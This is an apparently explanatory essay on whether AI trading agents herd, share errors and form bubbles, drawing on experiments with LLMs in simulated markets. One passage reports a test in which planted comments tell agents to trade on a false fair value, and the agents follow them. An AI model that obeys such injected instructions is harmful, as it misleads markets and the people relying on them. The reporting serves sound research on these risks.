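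Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave near-identical instructions to four LLMs: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each LLM saw the current price, the past trades and its own earlier decisions and reasons. Hansen and Lee (2026) revised the paper in March and presented it at a central-bank conference in June. The revision covers the same four LLMs and adds an estimate of how often the finance professionals had followed the crowd.

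| Share of decisions | People, price adjusts fully | LLMs, price adjusts fully | People, price lags | LLMs, price lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed both signals | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Followed one signal, no trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| – of which with the crowd | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| No trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
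| Traded against both signals | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee count a decision as rational if it follows both signals. By that definition, LLMs were rational in 61–97% of cases and people in 46–51%. Hansen and Lee found cascade rates of 0–9% for LLMs and about 20% for people, although the rate for people was 12% when the price lagged. They suggest that AI-powered trading could therefore lead to fewer bubbles caused by herding.

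The difference in actual herding is smaller than those figures imply. Many of the human cascades went against the crowd or happened when there was no majority to follow. The professionals went with the crowd in only about 5–6% of decisions, so the LLMs could not have herded much less.

Calling the LLMs' decisions "rational" is also too generous. When the price lagged, following the crowd would have been more profitable in 37% of their decisions, but they never did it. Their explanations show why, since in nearly two-thirds of them the LLM worked out the asset's value from its own signal alone. In one round, for example, there had been four purchases and one sale, and the price stood at about 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, so it should sell. But anyone who learned from the earlier trades would have valued the asset at about 83, even with a bad signal. Llama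 3 referred to market trends more often than the other LLMs, though it didn't herd either.

The same blind spot explains the LLMs' few cascades, all of which went against the crowd. After a run of sales had pushed the price to about 15, some agents bought despite a bad signal because the signal alone implied a value of 30. They did not seem to account for the information the sellers might have had. These LLMs therefore resisted the crowd largely because they failed to learn from it, a flaw that a trading firm would want to fix.

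### Telling the LLMs when to herd

Hansen and Lee then changed the prompt to tell the LLMs when herding would be the most profitable choice. With the lagging price, the LLMs ignored the signal in 59% of decisions, up from zero, and followed the crowd in 47%. Their average profit per trade rose from 3.8 to 15 units.

When Hansen and Lee told the LLMs to act as professional traders who maximise their firm's profits, the results barely changed. Making the game's currency worthless, or worth a million pounds a unit, also made little difference. Herding came back only when the researchers gave the LLMs the right answer, which they could do because they had written the rules of the market. A bank can't write that prompt, since nobody outside a laboratory knows when the crowd is right. But it could train a system by reinforcement learning on trading profits, and if past orders predict value, the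 system might learn this by itself.

Hansen and Lee simulated how each type of trader would affect prices over 100 trades, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. With the lagging price, markets of guided LLMs typically reached the correct value faster than markets of people or unguided LLMs. In a few runs, however, wrong signals started a cascade and the price never recovered. On a price scale of 0 to 100, the final error was 0.13 or less in three-quarters of the runs, but 99.99 in the worst. A supervisor who looked only at the typical run would conclude that the guided LLMs had made the market safer.

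Another variation tested whether the LLMs were reasoning about the signals or reacting to their colours. The original experiment used white for good and blue for bad. The results barely changed with green for good and red for bad. When Hansen and Lee reversed those colours, so that red was good and green was bad, the share of decisions that followed both signals fell to 51% with the lagging price. Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards. Llama 3 often bought on either signal and sometimes followed the crowd. Nova Pro still got most decisions right, and Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, was unaffected.

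A similar situation arises in real markets. Investors sometimes treat strong employment figures as bad news for shares because they expect higher interest rates to follow. An LLM that has learned to associate "strong" with "buy" could make the same mistake as Claude 3.5, and every copy of it would do so at once.

### Groupthink among machines

The psychologist Irving Janis described groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). His best-known case was the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. President Kennedy's advisers approved a plan with obvious flaws, and at least one of them, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, later regretted how little he had said in the meetings. Janis thought groupthink tended to occur in close-knit groups that were cut off from outside advice and had a leader who made his preference known. Members took each other's silence for agreement and put pressure on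 anyone who objected. He recommended that leaders hold back their opinions at first and assign someone to attack the plan. Janis relied on a handful of historical cases whose outcomes he already knew, and later laboratory tests only partly supported his theory.

People in a cascade see what others do but not what they know, though those others would often be glad to share it. Discussion ought therefore to be a good remedy for a cascade, but it may only make a group that suffers from groupthink more confident. Schlesinger and his colleagues fell into groupthink even though they could talk to each other.

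An LLM has no career or friendships to protect, so it lacks most of the motives Janis described. But LLMs tend to agree with whoever is addressing them, a tendency called sycophancy, and this could have much the same result. Researchers have therefore begun to test how LLMs behave in groups.

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, describes one of the first large experiments on how LLM agents come to agree. The researchers repeatedly paired agents at random and asked each to pick a name from a list. The agents gained points if they picked the same name and lost points if they didn't, and each remembered only its own recent rounds. Whole populations still settled on one name. Some names won far more often than expected by chance, even when individual agents showed no preference at the start,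 so testing a single agent would not have revealed the group's bias. Small groups of agents that always gave a different name could sometimes get everyone else to switch to it. It isn't surprising that the agents matched, because they earned points for it, whereas a trader gets no such reward for agreeing with others about what a company is worth.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) removed the reward in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unknown songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. In the new version, agents picked four titles from a list of 48, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Only some agents saw how many recommendations each song already had. The researchers tested 13 LLMs, with nearly 13,000 agents for each.

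Every LLM followed the counts. When songs appeared in random order, the LLMs' recommendations moved away from what independent agents had chosen, on average about nine times as far as in the human experiment. When the most popular songs came first, they moved four times as far, and for all 13 LLMs the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. The human crowds drifted back towards the better songs in 15 of 16 trials, while the LLM crowds showed no consistent tendency to do so.

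Two differences between the tasks probably help explain why LLMs followed the crowd here but ignored it in Hansen and Lee's market. In the market, every LLM had a signal of known accuracy and a calculation to do, while here it had a list of 48 titles and almost nothing to go on except the counts. Also, a song doesn't become more expensive as it becomes popular. The Music Lab is therefore close to the fixed-price setting studied in 1992 and lacks the correction that Avery and Zemsky identified, so its results apply better to which shares an agent decides to research than to what it will pay for them. Hashemi and colleagues also note that people heard real music while the LLMs read lyrics, which makes the comparison with humans rough.

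Other experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on how researchers present the crowd. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an earlier study in which an LLM answered a question after seeing a tally of other agents' answers. When agents instead held a round-table discussion, the herding shrank and, in some set-ups, vanished. One explanation is that advanced LLMs recognise a classic conformity experiment and give the expected response. If so, the same doubt applies to Hansen and Lee's result, because the experiment they ran on LLMs had been in print for well over a decade. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents in a simulated stock market an explicit disposition to herd. This made Qwen agents switch to the majority's trading style on weaker evidence but had little effect on other models.

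### When agents can read each other's reasons

A trader can see from a price that others have bought, but not why. Firms that run several AI agents can also let them read each other's notes, which in theory could help a great deal. If the third person in the 1992 example had known that the second bought on a coin toss, she would have given his purchase no weight. But sharing reasons can also do harm. If nine agents repeat one analyst's argument, a tenth may count it as nine pieces of evidence. Notes can also spread trading rules, such as "sell if it falls below 440", which have no effect until the price falls that far and every agent using the rule sells at once.

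*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI investors copy one another, using 200 agents over seven trading days in October 2026. The agents ran on Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and each managed $100,000 of pretend money at live US share prices. Each model had five groups of ten agents. In one group the agents worked in isolation, in three they used shared message boards under different rules, and in one they read one another's notes. The instructions never told agents to agree with or copy one another, and labelled other agents' messages as untrusted.

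In two of the four model families, agents that communicated held more of the same shares. Excluding the index fund SPY, pairs of isolated DeepSeek agents had on average 14% of their money in the same holdings, compared with 30–40% for pairs that communicated. For Grok, the figures were 8% in isolation and 20–44% on the message boards. The other two families showed no such pattern. GPT-6.1 Sol's agents mostly kept their money in SPY. All 50 Opus agents bought the chipmaker TSMC whether or not they could communicate, so copying doesn't explain their agreement.

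The experiment could tell the two apart because each morning a queue started the agents at different times, in an order unrelated to their past results. Some agents saw a colleague's new message before they acted, and others started too early to see it. Seeing the message made an agent about 7 percentage points more likely to repeat an eight-word phrase from it. It had no detectable effect on that morning's trades, though an effect of up to about nine percentage points is still possible.

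Rules spread more slowly. On 2 October, one Opus agent announced that it would halve its holding in a fund of semiconductor shares if the fund fell more than 2% behind the market while certain other sectors rose. Five colleagues restated the rule within 80 minutes, and all ten members of the group had adopted it before the market opened on 5 October. Only one Opus agent outside the group used it. But agents can also reach the same threshold independently, which an observer could easily mistake for copying. All ten members of one Opus group adopted the same warning level for corporate-bond yields, and three said they had taken it from the board. In a separate Opus group, nine out of ten wrote down the same level although nobody there had posted it.

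The groups differed most clearly in when they sold. In all 16 groups that communicated, a larger proportion of sales came within 30 minutes of another member selling the same stock than in the isolated group using the same model. The proportion ranged from 40% to 91% with communication and from 14% to 53% without. Few of these closely timed sales were automatic orders triggered by a set price. Fayaz and colleagues think the agents were most likely carrying out plans they had shared on earlier days. This is more worrying for market stability than the shared holdings, because the amount that arrived for sale at one time exhausted the buyers in 2010.

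Some of what the agents wrote looks like groupthink. Two Grok agents posted nearly the same trades two minutes apart, at the same prices, and both headed their messages "independent (not a trade instruction)", a label they had picked up from the group. DeepSeek and Opus agents also commissioned less research when they could read each other's work, so they had less private information to share. Some agents did dissent. One Opus agent warned its colleagues that if everyone sold the same hedge, the team would become "one levered semis bet". At least five members of the Grok group that shared notes wrote that they would avoid crowded shares or not copy their peers. That group earned the highest return of all 20 groups, but seven days of returns prove very little about skill.

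### Do the laboratory results still hold?

Hansen and Lee tested LLMs from 2024 and early 2025. Trading agents in late 2026 run on far more capable ones, so mistaken herding has probably become less common. Claude 3.7 already passed the colour test that its predecessor failed completely. Among the 13 LLMs that Hashemi and colleagues tested, those with higher scores on a general capability index strayed less from independent judgment. GPT-5 came close to the human level in the version with the stronger influence.

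The finding that LLMs never follow the crowd seems much less likely to last. It depended on their failure to learn from others' trades, and a better reasoner should recognize that four purchases and one sale are informative. With the lagging price, an agent that reasoned as well as the theory assumes would have herded in over a third of the decisions the unguided LLMs faced. Such an agent would make more money than those LLMs did, but would sometimes join a cascade that started from wrong signals. Hansen and Lee warn that later financial AI may behave differently from today's LLMs.

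Real trading agents may also have different information from those in the laboratory. Cipriani and Guarino gave each trader a separate signal, but agents in a monoculture may have no private information to ignore. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of simulated freight markets, describes such agents as starting with the cascade already complete. Herding experiments cannot measure that risk, so a low herding score is not evidence against it.

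The experiment by Fayaz and colleagues is the best evidence on agents that share notes because it used current models, but it is preliminary. A trading-technology company ran it, there was only one group for each combination of model and rules, and the researchers settled their methods after seeing interim results. The orders were also pretend, so they didn't move prices. In a real market, the rising price might have deterred some of the later buyers.

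## Do different AI systems reach the same conclusions?

The 50 Opus agents that all bought TSMC in the October 2026 experiment were copies of one LLM looking at the same market, so they could agree without imitating each other. It is less clear whether investors using different systems would reach different conclusions.

### How machines agree without copying

Shared data is the simplest reason different AI systems reach the same conclusions. If ten firms train ten models on US house prices from 1950 to 2005, the data will include no large nationwide fall, and all ten models will probably underestimate the risk of one, even if separate teams wrote the code.

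A shared base model has a similar effect. Few financial firms can afford to build a leading LLM, so most adapt someone else's. A bank can add its own documents and instructions, but many of the base model's mistaken associations will remain in both its version and its competitors'.

Systems that have nothing else in common can reach the same decision if they share an objective. Many funds try to keep their volatility, the size of the swings in their value, near a fixed target. If a market becomes twice as volatile, such a fund has to halve its holding, whichever model it uses.

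*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a case where several of these causes may have combined. Didisheim and colleagues built a strategy that trades on information language models extract from news articles. Its Sharpe ratio (return above cash divided by volatility) peaked near 4.5, then fell to 2.1–2.5 in the years after 2018, when suitable models became widely available. They attribute the fall to crowding by other asset managers. That is plausible, but profitable strategies tend to earn less once rivals find them, with or without AI.

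Before ChatGPT's release, Gensler and Bailey (2020) warned in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* that broad use of deep learning could make financial firms more uniform and more interconnected, and that rules written for older kinds of data analysis would probably fall short. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) raises a similar concern about analysts who all rely on the same one or two LLMs.

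### Why firms choose the same algorithm anyway

Firms could avoid reaching the same conclusions by choosing different AI models, but each firm may have good reason not to. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a mathematical model of hiring.

Two firms each hire one of three candidates, one of whom is outstanding. The firms choose in turn, and a coin toss decides which goes first. A human recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. An algorithm does better, ranking her first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%.

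Suppose two firms hire in turn from three candidates. If each firm has its own recruiter and the recruiters' mistakes are unrelated, the first firm hires the best candidate half the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter prefers her to the other remaining candidate 62.5% of the time, so one of the firms hires her in about 81% of cases. If both firms use the same algorithm, they share one ranking, and one of them hires her only if she is in the top two, which happens 80% of the time. The overall result is therefore slightly worse with the algorithm, even though it is more accurate than either recruiter.

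Neither firm will want to go back to its recruiter, though. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm gets the outstanding candidate 40% of the time with the algorithm and 37.5% with a recruiter. If its rival uses a recruiter, the figures are 47.5% and about 41%.

The loss in this example is tiny, and losses may be modest in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

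When companies share one algorithm, some of the people it judges can end up much worse off, even if it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose each of five banks wrongly rejects 10% of sound borrowers. If the banks' mistakes are unrelated, a sound borrower has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rejected by all five. If they all switch to one model that wrongly rejects only 5%, 1 sound borrower in 20 cannot get a loan from any of them. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this "outcome homogenization".

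Each firm in the hiring market takes a single candidate and leaves the others, and this limit protects that market. Financial markets have no such limit, so any number of funds can sell the same stock on the same morning.

### How many independent opinions are there?

Suppose N advisers estimate what a share is worth. Each adviser's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two advisers have correlation ρ. The error of their average estimate then has variance

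(σ²/N) × (1 + (N−1)ρ)

Independent advisers would have a variance of just σ²/N. Dividing σ² by the group's actual variance gives the number of independent advisers who would do equally well:

effective number = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

| Advisers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

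For 1,000 advisers with a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 1,000/500.5, or about 2. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so even a million advisers with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

The correlation ρ measures shared errors, so two advisers who agree because they are both right do not raise it. Human advisers' errors are also correlated, since advisers read the same newspapers and often went to the same business schools. If that correlation were 0.3, a thousand human advisers would provide about as much information as three independent ones. Replacing them with LLMs at a correlation of 0.5 would reduce that to about two, a loss of roughly one independent opinion, compared with 998 if human errors were uncorrelated.

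Asking one LLM to play many characters doesn't seem to change its conclusions much. Quantpedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* describes a test with investor personas of very different philosophies. Twenty-five personas gave essentially the same result as 100, and their portfolio shared 92% of its holdings with the answer to a single neutral request.

### Seven LLMs and 64 scenarios

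*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of ρ for investment decisions. The MIT and Harvard team, which includes the financial economist Andrew Lo, gave seven LLMs the same 64 scenarios about a share. The scenarios varied the gap between the share's price and its fair value, its recent trend, its volatility and analysts' opinions of it. Each LLM answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the answers.

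Any sensible trader buys a share that is cheap and sells one that is expensive, so the researchers first removed that part of each LLM's behaviour:

action = a + b × (fair value − price) + remainder

They then calculated how closely the remainders matched for each of the 21 pairs of LLMs. A single LLM's remainder had a variance of 0.021. Averaging across LLMs could not reduce the variance below 0.010, however many were included. These figures imply a ρ of about 0.48, which would make the seven LLMs equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand equivalent to only about two.

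More capable LLMs also agreed more with each other. A pair's average score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning explained 58% of the variation in correlation across pairs. Whether the same company had built both LLMs made no significant difference. The study gave different LLMs the same inputs, so it doesn't support the newsletter writer Klement's interpretation, in *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, that a capable LLM sticks to one answer however the inputs change.

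The estimate of 0.48 probably overstates how often LLMs are wrong together, because the remainder includes each LLM's response to trends, volatility and analysts' opinions, and some of those responses may be sensible, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. A weak LLM that answers erratically will not correlate with anything, so part of the rise in correlation with capability may come from stronger LLMs answering less erratically. The 21 pairs also come from only seven LLMs, each of which appears in six pairs, so the significance tests make the evidence look stronger than it is.

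The finding about companies is weaker still. The paper lists eight LLMs, two from each of four companies, so at most three of the 21 pairs can be from the same company.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison covering multiple-choice answers from over 350 LLMs, found the opposite on this point. When two LLMs both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer roughly 60% of the time. Two LLMs choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which would raise the figure even without shared training. But the correlation was substantially higher between LLMs from the same developer or with the same base architecture, which tempting answers alone wouldn't explain.

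Kim and colleagues also found more agreement among accurate LLMs, even though they counted only questions that both LLMs got wrong. Goel and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2025. Competence could still explain some of this agreement, if better LLMs fail mainly on questions where one wrong answer is nearly right. Buying from a different supplier therefore probably adds some variety, but less if both suppliers' models are very good.

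These studies are good evidence that LLMs share errors. But none of them included people for comparison, so they cannot show that there would be fewer differing opinions in a market if LLMs replaced human analysts.

### Are real portfolios becoming more alike?

*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares synthetic portfolios in a simulation calibrated to the statistical properties of US regulatory filings, which cover 99.5 million holdings. *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, describes the research incorrectly. It says that researchers at New York University studied nearly one million fund holdings and found portfolios becoming more similar as AI spread. Such a finding from real holdings would be the strongest evidence available, but the
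 paper did not compare real portfolios.

Meng and Chen measure how alike portfolios are with cosine similarity, which is 0 when two portfolios have no shares in common and 1 when they hold the same shares in the same proportions. In their simulation, average similarity rose from 0.21 to 0.30 between 2013 and 2024, or about 42%. It rose by 58% among institutions that used AI and by 19% among the others. Because Meng and Chen set AI adoption in the simulation themselves, the gap between the groups illustrates their theory but does not test it. They acknowledge this and call establishing a causal link between adoption and fading profits an important challenge for later work.

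In the actual filings of managers with at least $500 million, average similarity rose about 12%, from 0.089 in 2013–16 to 0.100 in 2016–22. AI may not have caused even that increase. A handful of technology companies became a much larger part of the US market in those years, so the portfolios of two managers who owned them would have become more similar even if neither traded. Index funds also grew. And AI funds were still uncommon at the end of the period, at least in Europe, where ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, found in *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025) that funds promoting their use of AI were a minor share of the industry.

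The paper's other widely reported figure is also a product of the model. It says that a profitable trading signal now loses half its value in about 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI. The formula is

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

where θ is the rate at which a signal fades by itself and δ is the extra fading when AI investors trade on it together. With θ at 0.012 a month and no AI, the half-life is 58 months. Reaching 18 months takes a δ of about 0.027, and Meng and Chen get there with 70% of institutions using AI and a correlation of 0.6 between their signals. They also apply the 70% to the 2010 flash crash, as an estimate of "AI/algorithmic" market share, which mixes up AI with rule-based trading. If signals really do fade this fast, it is bad news for hedge funds but good news for the accuracy of prices, because mispriced shares return to fair value sooner.

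Among real hedge funds, however, the returns of those that used AI moved together less than the returns of those that didn't. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) found this after identifying AI hedge funds from regulatory disclosures, job-market data and descriptions of strategy. Firms that adopted machine learning early may have been unusual in other ways, so AI may not have caused the difference. Many of them presumably also built their own systems, so the finding is little guide to what would happen if everyone used the same few LLMs. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has already made hedge funds alike.

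*ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) reports a study in which small investors' trading around companies' earnings calls became more like that of institutions after ChatGPT's release. The timing is consistent with AI leading investors to the same conclusions, though small investors and institutions might also agree because both have understood the call. According to CUHK Business School, Professor Wu, who studied what investors ask a generative AI service, thinks its answers mostly echo existing market sentiment. If so, the AI reflects agreement that already existed, although users who act on its answers could still push a price up.

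### More alike and safer at once

Suppose one woman keeps all her savings in her employer's shares and her neighbour keeps all his in a biotech company. If both switch to the same index fund, which holds a whole market's shares in proportion to each company's size, their portfolios go from having nothing in common to being identical, and both become much safer. A study that measured only similarity would count this change as worrying.

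AI advice seems to move some people in this direction. In field evidence that Baldinger published in November 2026, investors given an AI assistant moved 7.6 percentage points towards index funds and lost less to poor diversification. This is more direct evidence of AI's effect than the fund filings, which show only that two trends happened together. Similarly, *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that following GPT-5.2's recommendations would lead more people to hold diversified share funds. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) notes that Rossi and Utkus found an older kind of automated adviser helped the least diversified investors most.

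Other LLM advice makes portfolios similar but leaves them risky. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected stock recommendations from several LLMs every day. The LLMs favoured undiversified portfolios of large, highly valued companies whose shares had been rising. They chose companies mainly by how much media attention they received. The portfolios earned no clear excess return.

The prompts probably explain much of the contrast. *AI managed household portfolios*, a summary of the research, says the prompts asked for shares that would beat a market index. Someone who asks an LLM how to save for retirement may well hear about index funds, while someone who asks for winning shares gets a list of famous companies, much like everyone else's. The personas in the Quantpedia test also ended up with the companies most prominent in the media.

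The economist Wolf Wagner pointed out in 2010 that even good diversification can make a financial system more fragile. For example, suppose there are two funds and two unrelated bonds. In a given year, each bond has a 15% chance of losing half its value and a 5% chance of losing 90%. A fund must close if it loses at least 40% of its money. If each fund holds a different bond, each has a 20% chance of closing, and the chance that both close is 4%.

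Now suppose both funds split their money equally between the bonds. A fund can survive if one bond halves in value and the other is fine, because it loses only 25%. Each fund's chance of closing falls from 20% to 12%. But because the funds now hold the same bonds, they always close together, so the chance of losing both rises from 4% to 12%. The change is better for each fund's investors but worse for a regulator who fears a simultaneous failure.

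### When does agreement do harm?

Ross and colleagues tested how much AI traders agree when given good and bad information, using a simulated market for a single share. Over 100 rounds, the share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. Copies of one LLM traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random, and the price moved with the balance of buy and sell orders.

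As LLMs replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. In markets with only LLMs, the average error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini, the least capable of the three, did best because it placed the largest orders when the price was wrong. Agreement among the LLMs was useful here because they agreed on something true.

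The researchers then gave every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the stated fair value was 25–30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. Every extra LLM now made the price less accurate. With only LLMs in the market, the average error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. With the earlier generic, mixed comments, all three LLMs' orders had pushed the price in the right direction every time.

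The test was harsh because the comments included an instruction, and a person who believed them would also have sold. Each condition ran only three times. The study also doesn't connect its two main findings, because it never tested whether a market of more capable, more correlated LLMs does worse than a market of less capable ones. Every simulated market used a single LLM, so it is unclear how much mixing them would have helped, though it probably wouldn't have helped much, since all three LLMs made the same kind of mistake.

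LLMs can also be wrong together without anyone misleading them. The Straits Times describes a test by the investment firm Elm Partners, which showed four AI models advance copies of Wall Street Journal front pages and asked them to bet on US shares and government bonds. Claude and ChatGPT predicted the market's direction about as well as elite traders. But all four models bet far too much, with volatility of 20–40% when the recommended range was roughly 7–15%. If everyone in a market takes too large a position, a big enough move will force many of them to cut back at the same time, even if their opinions about the market vary.

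Investors who reach the same conclusions can lose money even when they are right about what their shares are worth. In August 2007, several quantitative hedge funds held many of the same shares because their human-designed strategies had led them to the same bargains. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo later concluded that at least one large fund had probably sold in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash. Prices fell, other funds lost money, and some of them also sold to reduce their borrowing. Many of the shares recovered within days, but too late for the funds that had already sold.

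Reliance on similar models need not drive market-wide selling, and in one simulation of AI investors it did not. Much depends on whether investors can keep their holdings when prices fall. A saver with no debts can hold an index fund through a crash, even if ten million other people own the same fund, but a fund that has borrowed nine-tenths of its money may have to sell after a fall of a few per cent.

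## Can AI traders create a speculative bubble?

AI traders that reason alike may all sell at once, but a bubble requires them to keep buying an asset for more than its fundamental value. No one has shown that AI agents caused a bubble in a real market, where fundamental value is a matter of opinion. Economists therefore study bubbles in laboratory markets, where they set the asset's income and can calculate its value exactly. Since 2025, several teams have run these experiments with LLMs in place of people.

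### How a wrong forecast comes true

Cars Hommes and colleagues described one such market in 2008. Six people each advise a pension fund, which can keep its money in the bank at 5% interest per period or buy shares that pay an average dividend of 3 per period. The advisers' only job is to forecast the share price. They earn 1,300 points for a perfect forecast and nothing if they miss by 7 or more. A fund buys more shares when its adviser forecasts a higher price, and a computer sets the price with this rule:

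price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

The advisers know the dividend and the interest rate but not the rule. The fundamental value is 3/0.05, or 60. If all six forecast 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60 and everyone is right. If all six forecast 100, the price is 103/1.05, or about 98. They have overestimated the value by 40, but as long as they keep forecasting 100, each forecast misses the price by only 2 and earns over 90% of the maximum. An adviser who forecast 60 while the other five forecast 100 would see a price of about 92, miss by 32 and earn nothing.

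This is a very pure form of positive feedback. Many markets have negative feedback instead. If farmers expect a high price for wheat, they plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price.

A constant error fades slowly in Hommes's market, because dividing by 1.05 removes about 5% of the gap between price and value each period. The price climbs faster and faster only if people extrapolate. Suppose the last two prices were 70 and 75. Advisers must forecast two periods beyond the latest price they have seen, so anyone who expects the rises of 5 to continue will forecast 85. If all six do this, the price becomes 88/1.05, or about 84, instead of the 80 that the trend implied. By following the trend, the advisers have made it steeper. They now see a rise of 9, forecast about 101, and push the price to 99.

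The experimenters reject any forecast above 1,000, though they tell participants about this limit only when someone tries to exceed it. The price therefore cannot rise above 1,003/1.05, or about 955. With human participants, prices peaked at about 790 on average, which is fairly close to that maximum and 13 times fundamental value.

### Fifteen LLMs, one at a time

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo, Hommes and colleagues (2026) gave 15 LLMs from five developers the same task, with nearly the same instructions that people had received. Each market had six copies of one LLM and lasted 50 periods, and they ran 6 to 20 markets per LLM. They counted a bubble only if the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row.

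| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average price | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 430 | 913 |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 425 | 954 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 255 | 919 |
| o3 | 100% | 145 | 810 |
| People | 83% | 204 | 790 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 187 | 428 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 76 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1, Gemma, OLMO-Instruct, Qwen2.5 and two small R1 models | 0% | 58–68 | 61–78 |
| GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 60–61 | 60–61 |

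The 83% for people is a rough figure because it represents five markets out of six. Bubbles also rose and fell at different speeds in human and LLM markets. In human markets, the price took about 16 periods to peak and then about three to halve. With Qwen3-14B, it took seven periods to peak and then nearly nine to halve. With o3-mini, it took almost 14 periods to halve after the peak.

In theory, perfectly rational investors could also sustain a bubble here if the gap between price and value grew by exactly 5% a period, because the gain would offset the bank interest that shareholders give up. Most of the LLM bubbles grew significantly faster than that, which suggests that the agents were extrapolating. With o3, however, only one bubble in six did.

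Saxena and colleagues think bubbles come from LLMs of middling ability, because the weakest can't project an accelerating trend and the strongest work out that the share is worth 60. Their claim about weak models is supported by an experiment with Qwen3-14B, whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched on or off. All 20 markets formed bubbles with reasoning on, and none of 40 did with it off. When the researchers left it off but told the agents to look for accelerating trends, 52% of markets formed bubbles. So a little more reasoning can make a market much less stable. The claim about the strongest models is less secure, because the researchers noticed the pattern only after seeing the results for 15 LLMs, and o3 is hard to class as middling when it was OpenAI's leading reasoning model at its release in 2025.

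When the researchers showed them the experiment's instructions, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash could name the original study. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes cited the pricing rule, which the researchers had not given it. Some of the good behaviour at the bottom of the table may therefore come from training data that described the experiment, although o3 could also name the study and still formed a bubble every time.

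### When most of the agents are sensible

Real markets contain a mixture of traders, and the sensible ones might keep the price near the asset's value. Saxena and colleagues tested this by putting six different LLMs in one market. When each LLM traded only with copies of itself, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think always formed bubbles and the other four never did. The researchers ran the mixed market 50 times, varying only the randomness in the LLMs' answers.

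Twenty-six of the 50 runs produced a bubble. In six of those, prices were fairly calm for the first 25 periods before the bubble formed. In 15 runs, prices stayed close to fundamental value throughout. With less randomness in the LLMs' answers, about 40–55% of runs still produced bubbles, but none of those bubbles started late.

The best-behaved LLMs, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, must have changed their forecasts. If they had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have passed 660, as it did, even with the other four forecasting 1,000.

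The researchers put one copy of Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. Both models started by forecasting 60, earned few points, and switched to following the trend. Switching is the right decision for an agent that earns points by predicting the price, because knowing the value doesn't help if nobody else acts on it. John Maynard Keynes made the same point about human investors in 1936, when he compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick.

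GPT-5 Mini gradually shifted from relying on value to following the trend, and averaged 320 points a period, less than the Qwen agents around it. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict the other agents' forecasts and averaged 536 points, well above their averages.

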